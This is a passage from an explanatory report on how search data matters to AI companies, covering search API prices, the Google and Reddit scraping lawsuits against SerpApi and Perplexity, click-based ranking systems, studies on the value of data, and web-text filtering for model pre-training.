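Sellers revise these prices often, and large customers negotiate their own. Google's older price covered 1,000 grounded prompts, each of which might involve several searches, so its two prices are not directly comparable. Even so, the independents were clearly cheaper than Microsoft and Google. SerpApi charged about three times Exa's price for results it took from Google, which suggests that some buyers will pay extra for Google's results.

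The prices also help explain why a large company would build its own index. At $5 per 1,000 searches, a chatbot that runs 10 million searches a day would pay about $18 million a year, and one that runs 100 million would pay about $183 million. At Microsoft's $35, the larger bill would be nearly $1.3 billion. The engineers that Ramaswamy thought Neeva needed would cost $30 million to $45 million a year, and the raw storage would cost less than that. An owner also has to pay for crawling and for machines to answer queries, so the break-even point is uncertain, but it is probably a search volume that the most popular chatbots can reach and most start-ups fall far short of. A start-up that builds its own index anyway gains independence from its suppliers but spends more than it saves in fees.

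### Scraping Google's results

SerpApi sends automated searches to Google disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. It is much smaller than Google. Novaknown reports that it has about 42 employees, a few million dollars in revenue, and customers including Nvidia, Uber and Adobe.

Google tries to block scrapers with a system named SearchGuard, which runs small tests on the visitor's browser and sometimes shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Scrapers get past it with borrowed internet addresses and software that imitates human behaviour. Google said in court papers that SerpApi's daily automated requests had grown by as much as 25,000% over two years, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026).

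Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025), Google's general counsel wrote that Google follows websites' instructions about crawling, while SerpApi overrides them and leaves sites no choice. She also wrote that SerpApi resells material that Google licenses from others, such as the pictures in Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts beside some search results.

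SerpApi replies that it gives access only to results anyone can see in an ordinary browser. In *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time*, it says that it bypasses no login, retrieves no private data and claims no ownership of the content. It has also defended its work as free speech. Critics of Google add that Google built its search engine by copying other people's pages without asking. The comparison is partly fair, but a site can block Googlebot with two lines in robots.txt, whereas it has no similar way to keep its text out of SerpApi's copies of Google's pages while staying in Google Search.

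Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, dismissed Google's whole complaint against SerpApi on 20 July 2026. She permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results. Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, summarised her view as "search results are public facts". She gave Google 21 days to amend its claim over licensed content. Google had not described the terms of its licences, so she could not infer that the owners of the pictures had authorised it to protect the pictures. According to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*, the judge rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue under the DMCA, and found that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard.

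Google filed a new complaint on 10 August with details of its contracts. One contract, in versions going back to 2017, requires Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content from outside access, according to Search Engine Journal. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this complaint too on 9 November. Google had until 30 November to file another, or the case would end permanently (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). No further complaint had become public by early December.

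A second case has so far had the opposite result. In October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other scraping firms. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses them of "industrial-scale, unlawful circumvention" of the protections around its content. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI for use in AI products, and it argues that Perplexity got the same text through Google's results without paying. As evidence, Reddit said it had set a trap by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could see, and that the post later appeared in Perplexity's answers, Search Engine Land reported.

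Perplexity answered that buying scraped data does not by itself break this law. In a motion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), the company called Reddit's account a "daisy chain" with a remarkable number of steps between Perplexity and any wrongdoing.

Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, let most of the case proceed at the end of July 2026. He rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any human visitor can read, comparing the system to a door that opens only for recognised residents. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found that Perplexity could be directly liable, because Reddit plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself and set the terms on which SerpApi's tool got past SearchGuard, and that Reddit could seek lost profits, because a company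 that can get posts through a scraper has less reason to pay for a licence. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, along with one of the claims against SerpApi's tool.

The two judges disagree less than the outcomes suggest. Engelmayer distinguished the first Google ruling because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google, whereas Google had said little more than that it had licences. Neither judge has decided whether scraping search results is lawful, because at this stage a court considers only whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a violation. The Reddit case was still at an early point in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

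The New York ruling is the more worrying one for AI companies because it reaches the scraper's customers as well as the scraper. A chatbot maker that sends its users' queries through a scraping tool could end up in Perplexity's position even if Google never wins a case. Google can also block scrapers without going to court. Schwartz observed in November that it was already successfully blocking many of them by technical means, and a chatbot that relies on them can suddenly lose its results.

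## How records of queries and clicks improve search

Google uses past clicks to help rank its results, so when a scraper copies those results, its customer benefits from other people's clicks. But the customer gets only the ranking for one query, while Google keeps the click records behind it. Even a rival that crawled every page on the web would have clicks only from its own users.

### From clicks to ranking signals

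The simplest way to use clicks is to count them. Navboost, the click table inside Google's larger log, Glue, links each query to the pages people chose after typing it, with separate counts by location and type of device. Google can look up the pages for a query or the queries for a page. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of the conversation in which Nayak described the table this way to James Allan, an expert witness for Google.

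If 400 people in Paris search for "slipping chain" on their phones and choose a bicycle shop's page, while 50 choose a manufacturer's, Google has a reason to show the shop first to the next person in Paris who makes the same search on a phone. Click records don't help with a query that nobody has typed before.

People click on the top link partly because it is at the top, so raw click counts can be misleading. Nayak told Allan about an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. For a query such as "currency conversion", a reasonable first link would get most of the clicks even if the second was just as good, and the signal would then help keep the first link on top. A Google engineer changed the calculation to account for position.

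A simple correction might divide each page's clicks by the estimated number of people who looked at its link. For example, if Google shows page A first and page B second 1,000 times, A might get 300 clicks and B 200. If everyone looks at the first link but only half look at the second, about 500 people saw B and 40% of them clicked on it, compared with 30% for A, so B should probably move up.

Clicks are also easy to fake, and a tempting title can draw people to a poor page. According to the notes, this is why Google doesn't simply predict clicks. It combines click counts with many other signals and pays human raters to score its results.

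Glue extends the counts to the rest of the results page, including maps, images and boxes of related questions. It also records spelling corrections and how long people stay on the page. If people who search for a shop's name keep tapping the map, Google has evidence that the map belongs near the top. Durrett showed the court testimony that signals derived from Glue also go into Tangram, which he discussed in connection with AI Overviews.

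RankEmbed can apply what it has learned from one query to another. It turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores their similarity by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. With two numbers per embedding (real ones have far more), a query at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 with a page at (0.9, 0.4) and 0.62 with a page at (0.1, 0.9). During training, the model learns to give high scores to pages that suit a query, so it can match "my bike skips when I pedal" to a bike shop's page even if the two share few words.

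| System | What goes in | What comes out | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Clicks on web results, with the query, location and device | Counts of how often people choose each page for a query | 13 months |
| Glue | Navboost's data, plus behaviour on the rest of the results page | Signals about links and features such as maps | 13 months |
| RankEmbed | A sample of search logs, plus scores from human raters | A score for how well a page fits a query | Part of 70 days or of one month, depending on the source |

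The two accounts of RankEmbed's training data conflict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, drawing largely on testimony from 2023, wrote that the model was trained on a share of 70 days of search logs, and redacted the percentage. The 2025 notes describe a sample from a single month. According to the notes, RankEmbed is also very good on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries". Nayak, however, had testified at trial that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, was particularly helpful with rare queries.

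The statements may refer to different versions of the model. They also make different comparisons. A model can improve Google's answers to rare queries and still handle those queries worse than common ones. By 2025 Google had a reason to stress how little data the model needed, because it was arguing that rivals could use its data to imitate its rankings.

In both accounts, RankEmbed needs much less data than Navboost. The court cited testimony that RankEmbed learned from a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models and produced better results. Better methods can therefore replace some data. But a small sample of Google's logs still contains many searches, and a company with few users might need most of its own logs to match that number.

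### Google's lead in query volume

Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all of its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices, according to figures Durrett took from the court's 2024 ruling against the company. The court also found that the 13 months of worldwide data behind Navboost were equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's data.

A search engine with millions of users has plenty of clicks for "weather" or "facebook", so this lead matters mostly for long-tail queries. Suppose an engine needs to see a query ten times in a month before it can tell which page people prefer. On average, people type the query 18 times a month on Google and twice on a rival. If the searches arrive independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* searches in a month when the average is *λ*:

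P(*k*) = *λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

Google has a 98% chance of getting the ten or more searches it needs in a month. The rival's chance is about 0.005%, or one month in roughly 1,800 years. In this example, having nine times the traffic means that Google almost always has enough data, while the rival almost never does.

Google's advantage is greatest for queries that are rare for its rivals but not for Google, such as one that Google would expect to receive 18 times and a rival twice. If the query were a thousand times as common, Google would expect 18,000 searches and the rival 2,000, and both could rank the pages well. If it were a tenth as common, they would expect 1.8 and 0.2, and neither could learn much.

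The rival could also wait 13 months, over which it would expect 26 searches for the original query and would almost certainly get the ten it needs. Waiting works for a query about slipping chains, where last year's best page is probably still good, but not for one about a road closure. Even after waiting, the rival would still have too little data on queries about a thirteenth as common as the original.

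The threshold of ten is invented, and real searches often come in bursts after a news story. Search engines can also pool clicks from similar queries, such as "slipping chain" and "bike chain slips", so a small search engine is at somewhat less of a disadvantage than in the example. Even so, Michael Schechter of Microsoft agreed in testimony that seeing queries Bing had never received could help it recognise patterns.

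### What studies have found about the value of more data

It is hard to measure how much click data improves results, because popular queries are often easy. Someone who types "facebook.com" wants a particular page, and a search engine could find it with almost no data. Comparing results for popular and rare queries would therefore overstate the effect of click data.

*Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) studied Yahoo search records and found that results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. The study measured this by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks the top link. That rate rose by three to five percentage points between a query's first search and its 5,000th, according to a comparison in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

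Schäfer and Sapi (2023) reported in *Complementarities in learning from data* that Yahoo learned faster from additional users when it knew more about each of them. They warned that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate the advantage of scale. The effect would also mean that a search engine that protects privacy by keeping no personal histories learns less from the same number of searches.

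An experiment can avoid the problem of easy and hard queries by changing only the amount of data. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports one run in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. The researchers drew 5,000 queries from five groups, from the most popular to the rarest. Cliqz answered each query 12 times with the same algorithm and index, using between 0.1% and 100% of its click data. Nearly 600 people then rated a selection of the results for 493 queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

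For the three more popular groups of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarer groups, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. Klein and colleagues concluded that small search engines need large ones to share their data, though this would probably not be enough on its own.

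The experiment is good evidence that clicks matter for rare queries, but weaker evidence of how much they matter. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, which probably made the data look less important than it is. The method of removing data may have made it look more important, because the researchers multiplied each click count by the chosen percentage and rounded down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it even at the 90% level. The experiment also could not show whether more data would have allowed Cliqz to catch up with Google.

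The 74% figure also depends on the size of Cliqz. A query that appeared once a week in its records might be common across Germany. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of searches in Bing's much larger logs were for queries typed fewer than 100 times in a year. Rare queries make up a large share of searches on either measure, but the difference is large enough to affect estimates of what extra data is worth.

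Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing through their first year. They looked at how the click-through rate changed when Bing put a different page at the top, and left out changes that had nothing to do with the ranking. For example, people may click less on a news story as it gets older, even if the results are just as good. The relationship they found is close to

click-through rate = *a* + *b* × ln(*n*),

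where *n* is the number of past searches for the query, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. Under this formula, going from 10 searches to 20 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. On their estimates, each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point.

One study estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks on the top link per 1,000 searches. Bing would gain hardly any users. In the study's simulation, Google's share of US desktop search stayed at 88.9%, and the average user benefited by one cent a year.

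The second result depends on how people responded to better or worse rankings in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users. Some Google users received $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points among those users, which could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of up to nine points. Many people who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected, so unfamiliarity with Bing seems to have kept them on Google more than the quality of the results did.

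Allcott and colleagues call their estimate from Bing's logs more speculative than the rest of their work. The estimate uses only new queries, most of which never become very popular, so they had to partly extrapolate the effect of Google's full data. Three of them had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

The studies differ more on the importance of the curve than on its shape. Even the flattening that Klein and colleagues saw at 20% of the data is compatible with the formula from Bing. Going from 20% to 100% is a little over two doublings, which would add about one percentage point under that formula, and raters judging about 200 popular queries could miss a change that small.

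Estimates of how much shared data would help differ, largely because the studies covered different companies. Bing already had a lot of data, and raters in the Cliqz study placed Bing's results between those of Google and Cliqz. With Google's records, a newcomer with almost no clicks could double its data many more times than Bing could. The Bing estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to Microsoft's gain, but it probably understates the benefit to a small search engine or an AI company starting its own.

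An AI company can also benefit from click data without persuading anyone to change search engines, because it already has users and wants better pages for its chatbot to read. It is still unclear whether better click data would noticeably improve the chatbot's answers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2025 that the plaintiffs had not shown that it would, and that Gemini had no distinct lead over other chatbots in factual accuracy. However, The Information reported that ChatGPT was answering some questions with scraped Google results that year. If that is right, rivals may have kept up partly by using Google's rankings.

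### Language models as a substitute for clicks

*What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, a July 2023 working paper by Bertin Martens for the think tank Bruegel, argues that chatbots may not need a large group of users to become good, because a language model learns from text before anyone uses it. If competing chatbots draw people away from Google Search, the paper suggests, forced sharing of search data could become unnecessary. The paper's description of pre-training is fair, but a chatbot that looks things up still needs a search system to rank the pages.

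A language model might do the ranking itself by rating how well each page fits a query. Developers can then train a smaller, faster ranking model on millions of such ratings. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on clicks. The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese search company Baidu, had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages. The rating method that worked best rated up to ten pages together and took 7.6 hours on eight graphics processors, which cost about $50 at the computing price given in the paper.

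Rankers trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, and those trained on the model's ratings did better on rarer ones. The clicks carried more information about a page's authority and quality, while the ratings were better at separating pages that answered the query from those that did not. Combining the two worked best at every level of query frequency.

Google's click data gives it the biggest lead on rare queries, so cheap ratings from the model could remove part of that lead. But the ratings were compared with the few clicks a search engine already had on those queries, and this comparison does not show how they would fare against nine times as many clicks. The model also rated pages that a search engine had already picked for its first page of results, while a newcomer would first have to find good candidates in its own index.

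Apple added millions of ratings from a language model to the click and download data behind App Store search, as described in *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel et al., 2026). In a worldwide test with real users, the share of search sessions that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains on rare queries. Apple considers this increase significant for a system it has tuned for years.

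Apple's ratings came from a small model with 3 billion parameters, which Apple had trained on judgements by human experts. The model agreed with the experts far more often than an untuned model ten times its size. A company without click data can therefore get useful ratings at low cost if it first pays for some expert judgements. But Apple added the ratings to its click data and did not test the ratings without it.

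Developers can also have a model write synthetic queries, which are made-up searches that a given page would answer. From the bicycle shop's page, a model could write "how to stop my chain slipping" and dozens of variations, giving a new search engine examples to learn from before it has any users. In April 2025, Durrett told the court that experts widely considered training on synthetic data experimental. The results from Apple and from Yu and colleagues suggest that this view is too cautious for search ranking, though both used real queries and only the ratings were synthetic.

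Synthetic (model-generated) queries don't show how many people want something. If a manufacturer recalls a bicycle chain, real searches show the demand for information within hours, while a model working from last month's pages is unlikely to generate those queries. Clicks can also show that people keep leaving a well-written page because its advice doesn't work.

A rival can use made-up queries more directly by sending them to Google and training on the answers. According to the notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, even a few hundred queries with their results could help a rival approximate some of Google's signals. The rival would still depend on Google's clicks and need access to Google's results. Durrett pointed out that Allan had not claimed such a copy would perform as well as the original.

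Language models can probably replace much of what clicks show about whether a page matches a query, but they are a weaker replacement for what clicks show about trust, current demand and local preferences. A new search company today needs fewer clicks than Cliqz did in 2020, but it would still benefit from having more.

### Chatbot conversations and browser records

Chatbots now produce their own records on a very large scale. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. The figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly total includes people who don't use the app every week.

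Chatbot records differ from search logs. A cyclist who reads a chatbot's answer may never click on a link, so the company does not learn which page she preferred. But she may reply that the advice failed because her bicycle has a hub gear, and the company learns more about the problem from that reply than it would from her quick return to a page of search results. The company can also see which searches the model ran and which pages it cited.

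Feedback on a chatbot's answer is harder to attribute to a particular page than a click on a search result. If the model combined five pages into a bad answer, one complaint does not show which page was at fault. Training on the pages the model cited could also reinforce its mistakes, because the model selected those pages itself. Much chatbot use, such as rewriting an email, produces no data useful for improving search.

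Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified that the company wants the product to become a "super assistant", with search as a necessary component, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future*. An assistant that finds a repair shop and also books the repair would learn whether the booking went through, which is better evidence than a click that the search succeeded.

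A browser can record even more, because it can track what people do on every site, including other search engines. Cliqz used such records to build its search engine. Klein and colleagues explain that its software, which people could also add to Firefox, sent the company anonymised records of users' searches on Google and Bing and the results they chose. A company with a popular browser can therefore learn from its rivals' results without running a popular search engine.

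Google has objected before to a competitor using clicks on its search results. In December 2010, it planted fake results for about 100 nonsense queries and had engineers click on them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Search Engine Land reported in February 2011 that a few of the fake results later appeared on Bing. Microsoft replied that browsing data from customers who had agreed to share it was one of many signals it used.

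Perplexity released a browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI released its own, ChatGPT Atlas, that October. Google has built Gemini into Chrome, the most widely used browser. Comet and Atlas could eventually give Perplexity and OpenAI the sort of data that Cliqz collected, but Chrome gives Google a large head start here too.

A company's promises partly determine what it may learn from these records. OpenAI's policy has been to train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and to exclude business customers' data by default. When it launched Atlas, it said it would not train on the pages people visited unless they opted in. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks such a promise, and some states have their own rules.

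European law is stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that AI developers may sometimes rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. Developers must show that they need the data and that people's rights do not outweigh that interest. Health information gets extra protection, and people often discuss their health with chatbots.

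In Europe, the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, also forbids Google to combine personal data from Search with personal data from its other services unless the user consents. Google therefore needs consent to merge a user's search history with their Gemini conversations, whereas a smaller company with both products would only have to satisfy the general privacy rules.

Anonymising the records makes them easier to use lawfully but can remove the most valuable part. Deleting names may not be enough to protect people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the example of someone in a small town who searches for a rare health condition, because others might recognise that person without a name. A common safeguard is to delete any query that only a few people have typed. This protects that person but also deletes many of the long-tail queries that a small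 search engine most needs to learn from.

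## How much a private crawl helps in training a frontier model

Click records help an AI company mainly with the searches its chatbot runs. Pre-training the model requires text, and a search company might have an advantage there because it holds more pages than anyone else or because it knows more about which pages are good. Developers discard most of a crawl before training, so knowing which pages to keep could matter more than having more of them.

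### From raw pages to training text

Leading labs publish little about how they filter the web. The best public substitute is DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), an open project. Its researchers reduced the pages Common Crawl had gathered before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens, to a training set of 3.8 trillion tokens. *Dataset Design for Large Language Models*, by Shankar, one of those researchers, explains each step.

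The first step in turning a crawl into training data is to extract the text from each page's code. The extraction program is meant to keep the article and drop the menus, login link and footer. Common Crawl supplies text files that are already extracted, but they keep much of this clutter. In tests on small models, using text from a stricter extractor instead raised the average score from 20.7 to 24.1. The score covers 22 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

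Fixed rules then remove about 80% of the documents. The largest cut comes from a program that identifies each page's language and drops everything except English. If the Paris bicycle shop wrote its page on slipping chains in French, DCLM would exclude it. Other rules drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are very short or repeat phrases, and pages with hardly any common words such as "the", which are often lists of file names.

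DCLM finds duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which runs of words have already appeared. It checks runs of 13 tokens and deletes a paragraph, or a whole document, if more than 80% of its runs are already in the table. The filter sometimes wrongly matches new text, but it never misses a run it has recorded.

The last step is a learned quality filter. The researchers trained a small, fast classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents, had it score everything that remained, and kept the top 10%. The choice of good examples made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the filtered text scored 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were answers to people's questions, some written by AI models and some taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Shankar admits that nobody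 really knows why the answers worked better.

| Step | Documents left from every 1,000 | Average score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 1,000 | 20.7 to 24.1 |
| Language and other rules | About 200 | No separate figure |
| Removal of duplicates | About 137 | 24.7 to 26.8 |
| Learned quality filter | About 14 | 27.5 to 30.2 |

The comparisons in the table come from separate experiments on models with about a billion parameters, so the gains can't simply be added together. The larger models scored 41.0 when trained on the finished DCLM dataset and 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset that relies only on rules and duplicate removal.

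The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, citing Durrett's testimony, wrote in 2025 that filtering had reduced one collection to 0.14% of its original size. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) gives the same figure and identifies the collection as DCLM. The figure is ten times too low, probably because someone misplaced a decimal point. DCLM kept 1.4% of its documents, or 1.6% of its tokens. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto ran DCLM's filters on a sample for *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), 2.1% of tokens remained. The mistake makes a giant crawl look more necessary than it is, because a developer who keeps one page in 70 needs far fewer raw pages than one who keeps one in 700.

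Later projects have changed the details more than the method. *FLUX* (2026) describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely similar in their core design, and says the hard part is choosing how strict to make each filter. A company that wants to turn a crawl into training text can therefore copy most of the method.

### Google's corpus and its search signals

Google pre-trains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, a very large collection of scraped web text that it keeps in Docjoins. The pages come with information that Common Crawl can't supply. The US Department of Justice cites Durrett's testimony that the pages have search signals attached, and an internal description of Docjoins as holding everything Google knows about its indexed documents, including ranking signals.

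The June 2024 email that Durrett showed the court is the clearest evidence that Google wanted to use those signals in pre-training. Its recipients included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Some of the approved signals were about the quality of pages and sites, and only a few people would be allowed to work with the sensitive signals. The sender had begun talking to Search teams that day about how to get the approved signals, and planned to weight pages in finer groups than the tiers of the search index.

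The Department of Justice also points to a document about pre-training the third version of Gemini that discusses using search signals to filter text. This makes it more likely that Google kept the idea, but the public evidence doesn't compare a model trained with the signals to one trained without them.

The government went further and argued that Google pre-trains Gemini on user-side data. Its example was Aquarium, a dataset Google used to prepare questions and answers for pre-training. But in the same filing, the government described Aquarium as question-and-answer pairs derived from web documents in Google's index, which Google could produce without click data. Aquarium is therefore better evidence that Google gets extra training material from its index than that it trains on user behavior.

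The DCLM paper tested PageRank, a signal from search, as a filter for training text. A small model trained on the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for a model trained on text without that filter. Pages with high PageRank include many home pages and shop fronts, which people want to find but which may teach a model little about language. The result shows that a signal that is good for ranking can be bad for choosing training text, but it doesn't show that Google's current signals, which are much richer than PageRank, would fail.

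### Durrett and Hitt on substitutes

Lorin Hitt, an economics expert who testified for Google, argued that a rival doesn't need Google's data because "there are many sources of accessible, high-quality, and substitutable data" for training. He listed public web pages, data licensed from other companies, and human evaluations, and said Google and its competitors use all of them. Durrett said Hitt's claim about substitutes was wrong and gave four reasons.

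Durrett's best objection was that Hitt had left Google's search index out of his list of pre-training sources. No rival can buy the full index, and it includes some pages that public crawls have never fetched. But Hitt could still be right about substitutes. A model can learn how to fix a slipping chain, for example, from any of a thousand pages, and it matters little which ones a developer has. The extra pages matter when they contain something the others lack, and Durrett offered no measurement of how often that happens.

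He also said that Hitt had ignored the use of user-side data in filtering training text and in AI Overviews. He is right that Google could filter text this way. But AI Overviews is a search feature that Google builds on top of Gemini, so it has little bearing on whether a rival can train a good base model.

Durrett's last objection was that synthetic data is experimental, which looks too cautious for pre-training as well as for search ranking. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a project at the chip company NVIDIA, used a language model to rephrase web text as one of its main ways to get more training material from Common Crawl.

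Testimony from OpenAI supports Hitt on training and Durrett on search. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the court that click-and-query data would help OpenAI build its search system, but he said of the language model itself, "we need no help with that". The US Department of Justice quoted this passage in its slides. OpenAI wanted access to Google's data and had every reason to overstate its needs, so the admission deserves some weight. But Turley was unlikely to say in public that his company's models were short of data.

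Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* criticises the court for dismissing Google's data advantage, and notes that a Google executive had publicly described its access to data as an edge in training. Executives also say such things to impress customers and investors. The statement is a reason to suspect an advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

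### Why model rankings can't settle the question

The court based its 2025 finding that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factuality or on other technical benchmarks on Hitt's evidence. Durrett, the government's technical expert, declined to give an opinion on whether Google's models were better than its competitors', and so never contested the point. Witnesses from Google described a close race. One of them, Eli Collins, said the top labs were "always leapfrogging each other".

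Newcomers had also caught up quickly. Hitt told the court that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached the top ten, though they might not have existed six months earlier. Neither company had a search engine, although xAI can draw on posts from its affiliated social network, X.

The position was similar in November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Neither company grew out of a search engine. Both run their own crawlers, so they are not short of web text, but they began many years after Google. This result would be very hard to explain if a search company's crawl gave it a decisive lead in training.

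A smaller lead could easily be hidden in the ranking. Researchers often describe the result of pre-training with a formula that Shankar also uses:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training tokens, and researchers estimate the other letters from experiments. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated *β* at about 0.28. At that value, ten times as much text cuts the last term by nearly half.

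Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a company that trains the same model on ten times the text also pays for ten times the computing. A company that can't afford this gets little pre-training benefit from a large crawl. A rival with less text can make up some of the difference with a larger model, and the two might end up with the same error. Better engineers can also improve the constants in the formula for error. Post-training, which the formula doesn't cover, then changes how well the model answers questions. Nobody can therefore work out the crawl's contribution from one final score.

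DCLM avoided this problem by keeping the model, training method and number of tokens fixed and changing only the data. Google could do the same by training two identical models, one on its own corpus and one on Common Crawl. It has published no such comparison, and nobody outside the company has the data to run it.

A research project using mostly a public crawl has nearly matched a model from Google, which has the largest private crawl. DCLM trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, and it scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Google's Gemma, an open model of similar size trained on 6 trillion tokens, scored 64.3%. This is only partial evidence of how much a private crawl helps, because Google may have used less of its search data for Gemma than for Gemini, and both models date from 2024.

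More recent developers still rely on Common Crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, says that most of the model's pre-training text came from 104 Common Crawl releases, gathered between 2013 and late 2024. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with web text from Common Crawl up to October 2025. These models show that open data is enough for a capable system. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the companies that build those keep their training data secret and may depend on pages that no open crawl contains.

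### Whether web text is running out

A larger crawl would become more valuable if everyone else ran out of text. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion. According to Shankar, that is 94 times the amount that would make the best use of the computing power. Companies train small models on this much text because they are cheaper to run than large models trained on less.

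By that estimate, the raw supply is at least ten times larger than these training sets. But if only 1.6% of it passed a strict filter, as in DCLM, the whole supply would yield about 3 to 8 trillion tokens, although a developer who kept languages other than English would have more. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens also contain a lot of repetition, because DCLM split the crawl into 100 parts and removed duplicates only within each part. Removing near-duplicates across the whole set would leave about 1 trillion tokens.

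Developers can use good text more than once. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten passes over DCLM's strictly filtered set can produce a better model than one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger, for the same total amount of training. In other experiments, the benefit of repetition fell off after about four passes. Four passes over DCLM's set would come to 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used.

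Another option is to filter less strictly. Su and colleagues argue that DCLM and similar datasets leave out too much text for long training runs. They combined several quality classifiers, so that a page needed a high score from only some of them. They also relaxed the fixed rules and added the rephrased text. Rephrasing a page adds no new facts, but it gives the model another way to learn the facts already there.

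Mohri and colleagues went much further and tested training with no filter at all. They drew a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as it helped. The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw sample. Some even improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order. A model that sees a shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" can still learn that France and Paris are related.

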